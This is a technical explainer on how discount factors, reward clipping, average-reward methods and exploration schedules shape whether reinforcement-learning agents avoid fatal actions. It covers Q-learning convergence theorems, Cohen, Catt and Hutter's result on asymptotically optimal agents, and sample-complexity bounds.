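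The result is easier to understand if gamma is read as the chance that the run continues after each step. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the fact that discounting is equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step. The average run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the **discount horizon**. A learner with a gamma of 0.99 plans as if every step had a 1% chance of being its last, whatever it does. Its chance of getting through 458 steps is about 1%, so a penalty of 100 that far away counts for about 1, the same as the bait.

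For other penalties and baits, the 100 in the formula becomes the ratio of the penalty to the bait. The break-even delay grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so a much larger penalty extends it only modestly. Raising the penalty tenfold, to 1,000, extends the delay from 458 steps to 687, while raising gamma to 0.999 instead extends it to 4,603.

In the income version, the learner loses future income worth 10 when it dies, so it is indifferent when 10 × γⁿ = 1. With gamma at 0.99, the break-even delay n is ln(10)/ln(1/0.99), or about 229 steps. Raising gamma lengthens this delay because the lost income is worth more and is discounted less at each step. At 0.999 the income is worth 100, and the break-even delay is about twenty times as long.

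| Gamma | Discount horizon (steps) | Break-even, penalty of 100 | Break-even, lost income of 0.1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 steps (3 seconds) | None: taking always wins |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 steps (31 seconds) | 229 steps (15 seconds) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 steps (5 minutes) | 4,603 steps (5 minutes) |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 46,049 steps (51 minutes) | 69,074 steps (77 minutes) |

The times are for an Atari learner that acts 15 times a second, because the console draws 60 frames a second and the learner repeats each action for four frames. *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Defazio and Graepel, 2014) recommends 12 decisions a second, because acting on every frame makes play jittery. It uses a gamma of 0.993, which puts the corridor's break-even delay at 656 steps, or 55 seconds at 12 steps a second.

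Step length therefore matters as much as gamma. If a designer speeds the learner up from 15 to 60 decisions a second and leaves gamma at 0.99, the 458 steps last less than 8 seconds, so a death 20 seconds away is no longer worth avoiding.

The third check from Knox and colleagues is to find the level of risk at which a gamble and a safe option have the same expected return, and to compare it with the risk people would tolerate. Suppose the corridor, like most real dangers, kills only with some probability. By the same arithmetic, the learner should accept up to a 1% chance of death for a bait of +1 if the death would be immediate, 2.7% if it is 100 steps away and 20% if it is 300 steps away. A designer who chose −100 with the 1% figure in mind may not notice that the acceptable risk rises when death is delayed.

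A higher gamma always makes the corridor less attractive, but this kind of consistent effect doesn't hold in every task. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies the discount rates at which the optimal policy switches. In one of its examples, these are the solutions of 0.1/(1 − γ) = γ, about 0.11 and 0.89, so the preferred option changes and then changes back as gamma rises. A designer should therefore check the reward at the gamma the learner will use.

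### A scratch and a death

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 removes the size of large penalties, which the break-even formula depends on. An injury with a reward of −1 and a death with a reward of −100 both reach the learner as −1. A learner that maximizes clipped reward should therefore choose a route with one death over a route with two injuries. In the corridor, "take" becomes worth 1 − γⁿ, which is positive for any delay and any γ below 1.

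Clipping also distorts gains. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) observe in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that a learner trained on clipped rewards pursues frequent rewards rather than large ones, which can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

Some implementations go further and keep only the sign of each reward. This can discourage fatal choices as well as encourage them. In the income version, the rewards of 0.1 for an ordinary step and 1.1 for the step with the bait both become 1. The bait then adds nothing, while death ends an income of 1 per step, so the learner should never take the bait.

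Reward clipping is still used because it works well on most Atari games. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many of these games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single learners on 57 games at once. The baseline learner reached a median of about 60% of human performance with clipping, and close to 0% without clipping or a replacement for it.

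The replacement tested there is Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced. It leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the numbers that the neural network has to predict, using a running estimate of their average and spread. Whenever the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same. A death with a far larger penalty than anything before it then produces a large but not ruinous correction. With Pop-Art, the multi-game learner scored 110% with clipping and 101% without. Later Atari learners have mostly favoured a different method, which squashes the predicted values, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Both methods keep the penalty for death larger than the penalty for a minor injury.

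Someone who wants to use only the environment's own reward has good reason to prefer these methods to clipping. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both clipping and a fixed discount factor as ways that designers train a learner on a hand-designed objective that differs from the one they use to evaluate it.

### Raising gamma

If the break-even delay is too short, moving gamma closer to 1 lengthens it. The learner still uses only the environment's own reward, but learning becomes slower and less stable, and the amount of experience needed grows steeply with the discount horizon.

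In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested the effect of raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 for four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. The final reward rate fell in 53 of the 60 pairings of algorithm and task, although some of the drops were within the noise. On Humanoid, a walking task in which falling triggers a reset, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random behaviour. On the swimming robot, however, two algorithms improved several times over.

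Raising gamma so that the optimal policy avoids death may thus produce a learner that does worse at everything, including staying alive, if it can't get close to that policy.

### Averaging instead of discounting

A more radical remedy is to drop gamma and maximise the average reward per step, so that a loss counts the same however late it arrives. R-learning, an early method of this kind, changes the Q-learning target from r + γ max Q(s′, b) to r − ρ + max Q(s′, b), where ρ is a running estimate of the average reward.

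In the corridor with resets, a learner that always leaves earns 0 per step. One that always takes earns −99 over n + 1 steps, which is a negative rate for every n, so there is no longer a break-even delay.

In the income version, if the environment resets immediately after death with no penalty, the learner can take the +1, die, and start again to take the next +1. This earns a higher average reward than the 0.1 per step from staying alive, so the learner should die as often as possible. To prevent this, the designer, having removed gamma, has to add a penalty for each reset. Any penalty above 1 is enough here, whatever the delay, but the environment's own reward doesn't include one.

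Researchers disagree about how to set this penalty. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that earlier work used a fixed penalty of 100. It instead bases the penalty on the average of recent rewards, and calls the best choice an open question. *RVI-SAC* (2024) lets the designer limit how often the learner reaches a terminal state, and adjusts the penalty until the learner stays within that limit. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that the step on which the penalty is applied can also affect performance significantly.

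Wan and colleagues show that the size of the penalty strongly affects whether a learner avoids resets. They compared learners that count only the rewards before a reset with learners that also count the rewards after it, minus a penalty of 10 per reset. On Humanoid, the algorithm soft actor-critic reset 1.4 times in 10,000 steps when it counted only the rewards before a reset. When it also counted later rewards, it reset 164 times and earned about 30% more reward, because falling over let it move faster. In a separate comparison, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut its resets from 215 to 2, and its reward before subtracting the penalty barely changed. In their Atari tasks, the penalty for losing a life was 1, so losing a life reduced the total reward only as much as missing one scoring event of any size.

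Average-reward methods also rest on weaker theory. Each discounted update shrinks errors by at least a factor of gamma, and the standard proofs rely on this. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the average-reward version lacks this property, however error is measured. Its guarantees also cover fewer problems. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes the widest class of problems in which an algorithm can be sure to find the best average from one unbroken stream of experience. Roughly, the learner must be able to get from any state to any other, apart from states it leaves for good early on. A permanent death breaks that condition. The survey *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant recent progress on average-reward learning but says many fundamental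 questions remain open.

### Centring rewards and using several gammas

Reward centring keeps the discount factor γ but makes high values of it easier to learn with. In a continuing task, each discounted value includes a constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the same in every state and doesn't affect which action is better. At γ = 0.999, this constant is a thousand times the average reward. A learner has to estimate it separately for every state, and small errors in those estimates can hide the differences in value between actions.

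*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan, Sutton and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, which largely removes the constant. In a task where the learner admits or rejects jobs in a queue, with a gamma of 0.999, ordinary Q-learning ended up with values around 1,434 and the centred version with values around 0.5. Ordinary Q-learning did worse as gamma approached 1, but the centred version did not.

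Centring doesn't change the break-even delay, which still depends on gamma, but it makes the gamma that the designer needs less harmful to performance. On the larger robot tasks of Wan and colleagues, it improved or preserved the performance of all the algorithms. It also removed the harm from adding 100 to every reward, which had severely impaired nearly all of them. High gammas still hurt long-term performance on those tasks, but much less sharply than without centring.

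Centring also brings back the problem of shifted rewards. Naik and colleagues warn that centring doesn't apply directly to tasks with episodes. In their example, a learner in a grid gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Centring turns every reward into 0, so wandering forever becomes as good as reaching the goal. In the income version, subtracting the average of 0.1 leaves a reward of 0 for each step of survival, so dying loses no future reward and the learner should take the +1. To centre such a task, a designer must first treat the reset as an ordinary step and then set a penalty for it.

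A learner can also keep several sets of Q-values, each with its own gamma, and train them all on the same experience. DeepMind's Atari program Agent57 uses a more elaborate version of this method. The estimates with a lower gamma settle quickly, and those with a higher gamma can settle later. This takes more memory and computing, and the learner still needs a way to choose which set controls its actions. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, "take" is worth about +1 at a gamma of 0.99 and about −36 at 0.999, so the learner will stay out only if the second set is in control.

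Centring may make it easier to change gamma during learning. When gamma changes, most of the resulting change in a value comes from the constant, which a centred learner can recalculate at once from its estimate of the average reward. Naik and colleagues imagine learners that use a low gamma while the world is unfamiliar and a higher one once it is predictable, but they leave building one to future work. In the corridor, such a learner would take the bait at first and avoid it only after gamma had passed the break-even point.

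## Exploration schedules that guarantee convergence, and deaths that void the guarantee

Even if the best policy at the chosen gamma avoids the death, a Q-learner still has to find that policy by trial and error. A theorem guarantees that it will, given unlimited experience. But one of the theorem's conditions is that the learner keeps taking the fatal action, which it can do only if something brings it back to life after each death.

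### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan proved that a Q-learner's estimates converge to the correct Q-values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate table entry for each pair.
- The rewards are bounded, meaning that no reward is larger in size than some fixed number.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
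- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The condition on learning rates rules out two kinds of failure. If the rates fall too fast, the learner stops moving before it arrives. With rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of an entry's initial error remains forever, even if every target is exactly right. If the rates don't fall at all, the learner never stops reacting to luck. Suppose the last step of the corridor costs 100 only half the time, at random. The correct value is −50, but with alpha fixed at 0.1 the estimate keeps wandering around −50 with a typical error of about 11. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on avoid both problems. (The original corridor has no randomness, so a constant alpha does no harm there.)

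The last condition matters most for death. Watkins and Dayan concede that it is strong, but add that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee the best policy under a weaker one. Any finite number of tries can be unlucky. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 5 but kills one traveller in a hundred, with a penalty of 100 for death. Taking it is worth about +4 per trip on average. If the learner dies on its first trip and never tries the shortcut again, it will never find out that the death was bad luck.

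But the tries don't have to come from one continuous life. Watkins and Dayan note that each step of experience may start somewhere other than where the previous one ended, so steps from a simulator or another learner's records count as much as the learner's own. Someone who wants to train on the environment's own reward alone can let all the deaths happen in simulation, provided the simulator accurately reproduces what kills the learner.

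### Why the estimates settle

The proof is easiest to follow for a learner that already knows how its world works. Such a learner can recompute every entry in the table, in one sweep, from the rewards and its current estimates for the next states. Any error in those estimates is multiplied by gamma when it enters the new value, so the largest error in the table after a sweep is at most gamma times what it was before. This makes the sweep a **contraction**, and repeating it drives every error to zero.

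A Q-learner has no model of its environment and observes only one outcome at a time. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, treat the Q-learning update as a noisy version of the same operation. A single observed outcome may be far from the average, but these errors average to zero, and the shrinking learning rates smooth out the noise. This connects Q-learning to stochastic approximation, a branch of mathematics dating from the 1950s for solving equations from noisy measurements.

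Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, independently reached a similar result, and his proof shows why the learner has to keep trying every action in every state. Suppose that from some point on, no error in the table exceeds a bound D. Once the learner has updated every entry enough times, no error will exceed a new bound only slightly above gamma times D. The argument then repeats from the smaller bound, and each round again requires enough updates to every entry. If the learner stops trying an action in some state, that entry keeps its old error, which can spread to the estimates for all the states that lead there.

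His version also relaxes some conditions. Rewards may be unbounded as long as their variance is controlled, and the learner may use its past experience to decide what to try next, as any sensible explorer does.

Watkins and Dayan's own proof instead treats each step of experience as a card in a deck. The learner's estimates are exactly the correct values for a game that draws its outcomes from this deck, and the game resembles the real world more closely as the deck grows. If the learner has tried an action only three times, the deck has only three cards for that action, no matter how long the learner spends on other actions.

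### Correct values and good behaviour

Q-learning's value estimates converge even if the learner picks its actions at random forever. In the corridor, such a learner would learn the correct value of −35.6 for "take" and still choose it in half of all episodes.

At the other extreme, a purely greedy learner, which never explores, has no such guarantee. Even so, *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) points out that purely greedy learners had some impressive successes, including Tesauro's backgammon program. The dice probably helped that program by pushing it into positions it would not have chosen.

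Singh and colleagues describe exploration schedules that get both the values and the behaviour right. They label them **GLIE**, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". Such a schedule has two properties:

- In every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it tries each action infinitely often.
- The probability that it picks anything other than its best-rated action falls to zero.

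These pull against each other, but an epsilon of 1 divided by the number of visits to the current state satisfies both. Epsilon clearly goes to zero. On the nth visit to a state with m actions, the chance of picking any particular action is at least 1/(m × n), and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. By a standard result in probability, the Borel–Cantelli lemma in its extended form, an event happens infinitely often exactly when its chances add up to infinity. (Singh and colleagues prove the result for c/visits with c below 1, but the same argument covers 1.)

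With a schedule like this, a Q-learner's estimates converge to the correct values and its behaviour converges to the best policy.

### What the schedule costs in deaths

If one of the actions is fatal, the learner has to try it infinitely often too, so the deaths never stop, although their rate falls to zero.

Take a state with four actions, one of them fatal, and suppose the learner has already learned to rate a safe action best. It now dies only when exploration happens to pick the fatal action, which has a chance of ε/4 on each visit. The expected number of such deaths depends on the schedule:

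| Visits to the state | ε = 1/visits | ε fixed at 0.1 | ε = 1/visits² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 25 | 0.41 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 25,000 | 0.41 |
| 1 billion | 5.3 | 25 million | 0.41 |

When ε is 1/visits, the expected number of exploratory deaths is only about 3.6 over the first million visits, and the second million adds only 0.17. The expected total passes ten after roughly 10¹⁷ visits.

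The schedule in the last column breaks the guarantee, although its results look even better. Its exploration probabilities add up to a finite number, and for each action, including the fatal one and the best one, there is a 64% chance that exploration never picks it.

A learner could instead avoid actions that it rates very badly. Boltzmann exploration does this by making the probability of each action depend on its estimated value. Singh and colleagues give a version that meets both GLIE conditions. In a state with four actions, it picks the worst-rated one on the nth visit with probability between about 1/(3n) and 1/n. That is no safer than epsilon-greedy choice, which picks it with probability 1/(4n). Other schedules can make the expected number of deaths grow more slowly, but by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, it is still infinite for any schedule that tries the fatal action infinitely often.

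In the corridor, the learner behaves well long before its values are correct. It starts leaving as soon as its estimate for "take" drops below 0. From then on it chooses "take" only when exploring, so the estimate moves towards −35.6 very slowly. With alpha at 0.5, the learner needs about fifty more deaths to get within 1 of the correct value, and with an epsilon of 1/visits, those deaths would take more than 10⁴⁰ episodes. In practice, the learner will always underestimate how bad the corridor is. This does no harm unless something changes the comparison, such as a larger bait.

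### Exploration that never fades

Many practical learners keep epsilon constant, which suits an environment that may change. But it also makes them unlikely to survive long stretches of danger. Suppose a learner is walking along a cliff edge, and one of its four possible moves would take it over. With epsilon at 0.1, it has a 2.5% chance of falling on each step, even if it knows where the cliff is. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

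In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare Q-learning with Sarsa on a cliff walk, also with an exploration rate of 0.1. After the early learning, Q-learning collects a total reward of roughly −50 per episode and Sarsa roughly −25. The shortest route takes 13 steps, so a learner that followed it without random moves would score −13.

Most of Q-learning's shortfall comes from falls. The route along the edge passes ten cliff cells, and the start is also next to the cliff, so about one attempt in four ends in a fall. That is about a third of a fall per completed crossing, a loss of about 32 points. Sarsa's longer route takes a few more steps but avoids nearly all of these falls.

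Sarsa learns to be cautious without an added penalty because its estimates include the effects of the learner's own random moves. This supports the purist position, because behaviour that looks a lot like fear of heights can come from the environment's reward alone.

When a learner counts its exploratory moves in valuing actions, the best action can also depend on how much it explores. Singh and colleagues give an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state, moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9 if the learner always acts optimally afterwards. If it explores half the time, right is worth 58.6 and left 58.8, so left is better. They prove that with a fixed amount of exploration of this general kind, Sarsa converges to the best policy available to a learner that can't stop exploring, while Q-learning in general does not.

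Singh and colleagues call this arrangement somewhat self-contradictory. The proof requires the learning rate to fall to zero while exploration continues. Eventually, the learner still dies from its random moves but can no longer learn from the deaths. Designers should normally turn exploration off once training is finished.

### Death without a reset

The learner can keep learning after the deaths in the table only because each one ends with a reset. Without a reset, death is a **trap**, a state the learner can never recover from, so the first death breaks the condition that the learner must try everything infinitely often.

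Changing the schedule can't fix this. In the state with four actions, an epsilon of 1/visits gives the learner a 2.6% chance of avoiding an exploratory death for a million visits and no chance of avoiding one forever. An epsilon of 1/visits² raises the chance of avoiding one forever to 64%, but the learner may then never explore the other actions either, because the schedule gives untried fatal and useful actions the same probability. An action's exploration probabilities either add up to infinity, in which case a fatal action is certain to kill the learner eventually, or to a finite number, in which case the learner may never try a useful one.

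Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can get from every state to every other state, and so can recover from any mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory relies on this assumption or a similar one, usually called *ergodicity*.

A reset can also come from other learners that share the same table. If one robot in a fleet drives into a lake, it updates the shared entry for all the others. The table remains after the robot is destroyed, so the theorem applies to the table as long as the supply of robots lasts. It doesn't apply to a learner that is the only one of its kind, or to a death that destroys the whole fleet.

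### What Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that the problem remains for any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, whether it explores at random or by a more sophisticated method.

They consider an agent that lives a single life without resets and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its environment can have infinitely many states and rules that change over time, as long as a computer could calculate its probabilities.

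An agent is **asymptotically optimal** if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best that is still possible from its current position. This standard is lenient enough that an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it, since nothing better is possible from there.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to the agent or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

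The proof is by contradiction, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps reaching the top of a cliff, and it jumps off only a finite number of times, say n, and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that after the next jump the agent receives the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it.
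3. Since the agent never makes that jump, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
4. In the second world, it passes up eternal maximum reward every time it stands on the cliff. By the No Heaven assumption, what it gets instead stays well below the maximum, so its expected reward never approaches the best possible. This contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

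Thompson sampling, one of the known methods with a guarantee of this type, shows how it happens in practice. The agent picks one of its theories about the world at random, with likelier theories picked more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. A theory in which jumping is wonderful may be very improbable, but until the agent has jumped, nothing has refuted it. Sooner or later the agent will pick that theory and act on it. (This method meets only a weaker standard, which concerns the agent's average shortfall. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for that case.)

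The agent has to jump because its guarantee covers every computable environment, including implausible ones. An agent with a guarantee for a narrower set of worlds, in which cliffs always kill, would have no reason to jump. Cohen and colleagues say that their result applies to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. The theorem shows that a learner without prior knowledge can't be both safe and sure of eventually doing as well as possible, not that every capable learner will kill itself.

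The word "incapacitated" can also mislead, because it applies even to a robot that does its job perfectly behind a fence that keeps it from the cliff. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to cause its own destruction. Staff at mental hospitals know that even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm. The reply seems right for a general-purpose agent but much less so for a warehouse robot.

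The proof holds no matter how much reward the real environment takes away for danger. Adding a penalty for standing near the cliff would not save the agent, because there is still a computable world in which the next jump leads to maximum reward forever. The theorem is therefore an argument for prior knowledge or for giving up the guarantee, not for reward shaping over the environment's own reward.

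### Declining to explore

A learner that can predict the consequences of an action doesn't have to try it. People avoid jumping off cliffs without ever having done it, even though they have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring for good once it judges that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the agent chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this date will never come. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9.

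At the start, an agent that tries the uncertain action once can expect an average of about 0.59 per step, compared with 0.5 if it never does. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so it stops exploring. If the date was step 150, the agent will never benefit from it, but stopping was reasonable given what it knew.

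The same reasoning works in a corridor without a reset. If the learner believes that the corridor ends in death with probability p and is otherwise harmless, "take" is worth 1 − 36.6p, so it should leave if p is above about 2.7%. Whether it enters therefore depends on the value of p it believes before its first step. If it starts at 3%, it never enters, but if it starts at 2%, it enters and may die.

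The learner can't get that belief from the reward, because it hasn't received any yet. The belief might come from the designer, from earlier corridors with resets, or from things the learner can observe, such as bones on the floor. None of these adds to the reward, so a purist can accept them all without contradiction. But the claim then changes from "reward is enough" to "reward is enough for a learner that already knows roughly what is dangerous".

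Foresight can also fail, because a learner that avoids everything it believes to be fatal never discovers which of those beliefs are false. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. A learner can also come to underestimate danger. Martin and colleagues showed that an AIXI agent that survives a series of real risks becomes more and more confident that there was no danger.

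Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. This replaces the original guarantee with one that the agent will do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

### When a neural network replaces the table

The theorem covers only learners that store a separate estimate in a table for every state and action. Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge when the estimates are stored in other ways. An Atari screen has far too many possible states for a table, so practical learners use a neural network, which computes its estimates from a limited number of adjustable weights. Changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others.

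This can destroy the contraction. Suppose a learner has a single weight w, and its estimates for two successive cells are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, and the episode ends after the second cell, so the correct value of w is 0. Suppose w starts at 1. With gamma at 0.99, the target for the first cell is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w. This is larger than the current estimate, so the update increases w, which also raises the estimate for the second cell and therefore the next target. With alpha at 0.1, each update of the first cell multiplies w by 1.098, so after fifty such updates w is more than 100.

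Each update to the second cell multiplies w by 0.6, pulling it back towards 0. The learner converges if it updates both cells equally often, but diverges if it updates the first cell six times for every update to the second. With a table, the learner's choice of what to try affects only how soon it gets the right answer, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, but with shared weights that choice can determine whether it converges at all. Sarsa is somewhat more robust, since with simple approximators its estimates provably stay within a fixed range, although they may never settle.

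The exploration schedule also loses its basis in a complex game, because an epsilon of 1/visits requires the learner to count its visits to each state, and it may never see exactly the same state twice. Using the total number of steps instead is not equivalent. If the learner reaches some kind of situation only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an epsilon of 1/steps gives it an average of one exploratory choice there in its whole life. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to explain why such simple schedules fail in general environments.

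In practice, designers choose a schedule by trial and error. Mnih and colleagues lowered the deep Q-network's epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and then left it there. At 15 decisions a second, one or two decisions every second were still random, so the network had to learn about danger while random moves kept interrupting its play.

In return, the designer gets generalisation. After dying in one pit, a network may avoid a new pit that looks similar, whereas a table learner has to learn about each pit separately. Generalisation can prevent many deaths, and it gives the learner a crude way to predict the results of actions it has never tried. But the network is not guaranteed to generalise correctly, and because it uses the same weights for different situations, later training can overwrite what it has learned about pits.

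## Estimating how much experience the guarantee requires

A learner that stores its estimates in a table keeps the convergence guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't limit how long learning takes. The learner might need an afternoon to get the right answer, or longer than the age of the universe. Even a detail such as how fast the learning rate falls can make that difference.

### One state, 10³⁰ updates

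The simplest slow case has one state and one action. Every step gives a reward of 0.1 and leads back to the same state, like the endless safe life in the income version of the corridor. With gamma at 0.99, the correct value is 10. Nothing is random, so after one step the learner has seen the only possible transition and its reward.

Suppose the estimate Q starts at 0 and the learning rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. The target is 0.1 + 0.99 × Q, so if Q is too low by some amount, the target is too low by 99% of that amount. Moving all the way to the target would remove only 1% of the error, and moving a fraction α of the way removes α times 1%:

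new error = old error × (1 − 0.01 × α)

With α equal to 1/t at update t, the share of the original error that remains after n updates is

(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/n) ≈ n^(−0.01)

The approximation works because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like the natural logarithm of n. For other discount factors, the exponent is −(1 − γ). Halving the error at γ = 0.99 therefore takes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as many updates. After a million updates, 87% of the error remains, and the learner values an endless safe life at about 1.3.

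Learning rates of 1/t make the estimate a plain average of all the targets so far. This works well for noisy readings of a fixed number, but here the early targets were wrong because the estimate itself was wrong, and they always count as much as later ones.

A learner can die because it learns the value of surviving too slowly. In an income corridor of ten cells, "take" is worth about 2 (the bait of 1, plus ten or so steps of income), while leaving the bait is worth 10. The estimates along the corridor settle fairly quickly because the corridor is short and the value of its ending is known. The estimate for the safe life starts at 0 and takes billions of updates to pass 2. Until then the learner favors "take", which leads to its death, even though the reward is correct and the learner explores enough.

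*The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvari, 1997) proves a bound of this form for Q-learning in general. When gamma is near 1, the error eventually shrinks at least as fast as t^(−R(1 − γ)), where R is how often the learner tries its least-tried action divided by how often it tries its most-tried one. If the learner tries a fatal action once for every hundred times it tries its most common action, R is 0.01, and R(1 − γ) is 0.0001 at a gamma of 0.99. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and Szepesvari says it is not exact.

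He also notes that a model-based learner converges faster. In the one-state example, it records after a single step that the reward is 0.1 and the state repeats, and can then compute the correct value immediately.

### Better learning rates

A simple remedy is to lower the learning rate more slowly. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with rates of 1/t the required time grows exponentially with the discount horizon, and they gave a simple example showing that a better proof could not remove this growth. With rates of 1/t^ω, where ω (omega) lies between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially, because recent targets outweigh the old, bad ones.

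Another option is to stretch the 1/t schedule to suit the discount horizon, using 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t). In the one-state example, the factors then cancel, leaving a fraction 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) of the original error after n updates. The table gives the number of updates needed to halve the original error in that example.

| Learning rate at update t | Gamma 0.99 | Gamma 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |
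| 1/t^0.8 | about 700,000 | about 53 billion |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Constant 0.1 | about 690 | about 6,900 |

The first three rows all satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem. So a learner that fails with 1/t may only need a different schedule, and a designer should rule this out before concluding that the reward is too weak to learn from.

A constant learning rate does well here only because the example has no noise. In *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization*, Bonnerjee, Lou and Wu (2026) write that the usual options are constant rates, which leave a persistent bias, and polynomially falling rates, which converge prohibitively slowly. They analyse a rate that falls linearly to zero over the length of training, which the designer has to decide in advance. Starting from 0.1, this rate would halve the error in the one-state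 example in about 1,400 updates.

### The cost of a longer horizon

Noise makes everything more expensive, and a longer discount horizon multiplies the expense. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how badly this can go for Q-learning. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a simulator that supplies one fresh sample for every table entry in each round. To get every entry within ε of its correct value (ε here is an accuracy, not an exploration rate), Q-learning needs a number of samples on the order of

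number of table entries / ((1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

The experience required grows with the fourth power of the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Earlier proofs had shown only that the fifth power was enough. Li and colleagues also constructed a task with four states on which Q-learning needs the fourth power, so the formula can't be improved. The best possible method needs the third power, which both model-based learning and a version of Q-learning with less noisy targets achieve.

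The next table converts this into samples per table entry for an accuracy of 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The times assume 15 decisions a second, as in the Atari examples.

| Gamma | Discount horizon | Q-learning | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 million (77 days) | 1 million (19 hours) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1 trillion (2,100 years) | 1 billion (2 years) |

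Some of the increase comes from a stricter accuracy requirement. Values can reach 100 at a gamma of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so an error of 1 is a smaller fraction of the range in the second row. Even so, a designer who raises gamma to give a distant death more weight should expect the learner to need more experience, possibly thousands of times as much.

Q-learning needs that extra power of the horizon because its target takes the maximum over estimated action values. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages +0.5 instead of 0. The learner passes this overestimate back to earlier states, and correcting it there takes a lot more data. Li and colleagues show that when each state has only one action, and so there is no maximum to take, the data needed by the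 same update grows with only the third power of the horizon.

### Actions the learner rarely tries

A real learner follows one path through the environment and updates only what it passes, rather than getting a fresh sample of everything in each round. Li and colleagues therefore replace the number of table entries in the formula with 1/μ, where μ (mu) is the share of steps that the learner spends on its least-visited combination of state and action. If a table has 1,000 entries and the learner visits them equally often, 1/μ is 1,000. If the learner takes one particular fatal action only once in a million steps, 1/μ is at least a million, and the guaranteed time is at least a thousand times as long.

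The formula assumes that the learner follows a fixed policy that keeps returning to every part of the environment, so the environment must reset after each death. It also estimates the experience needed to make every entry in the table accurate. A designer who cares only about one decision at the start may need much less experience.

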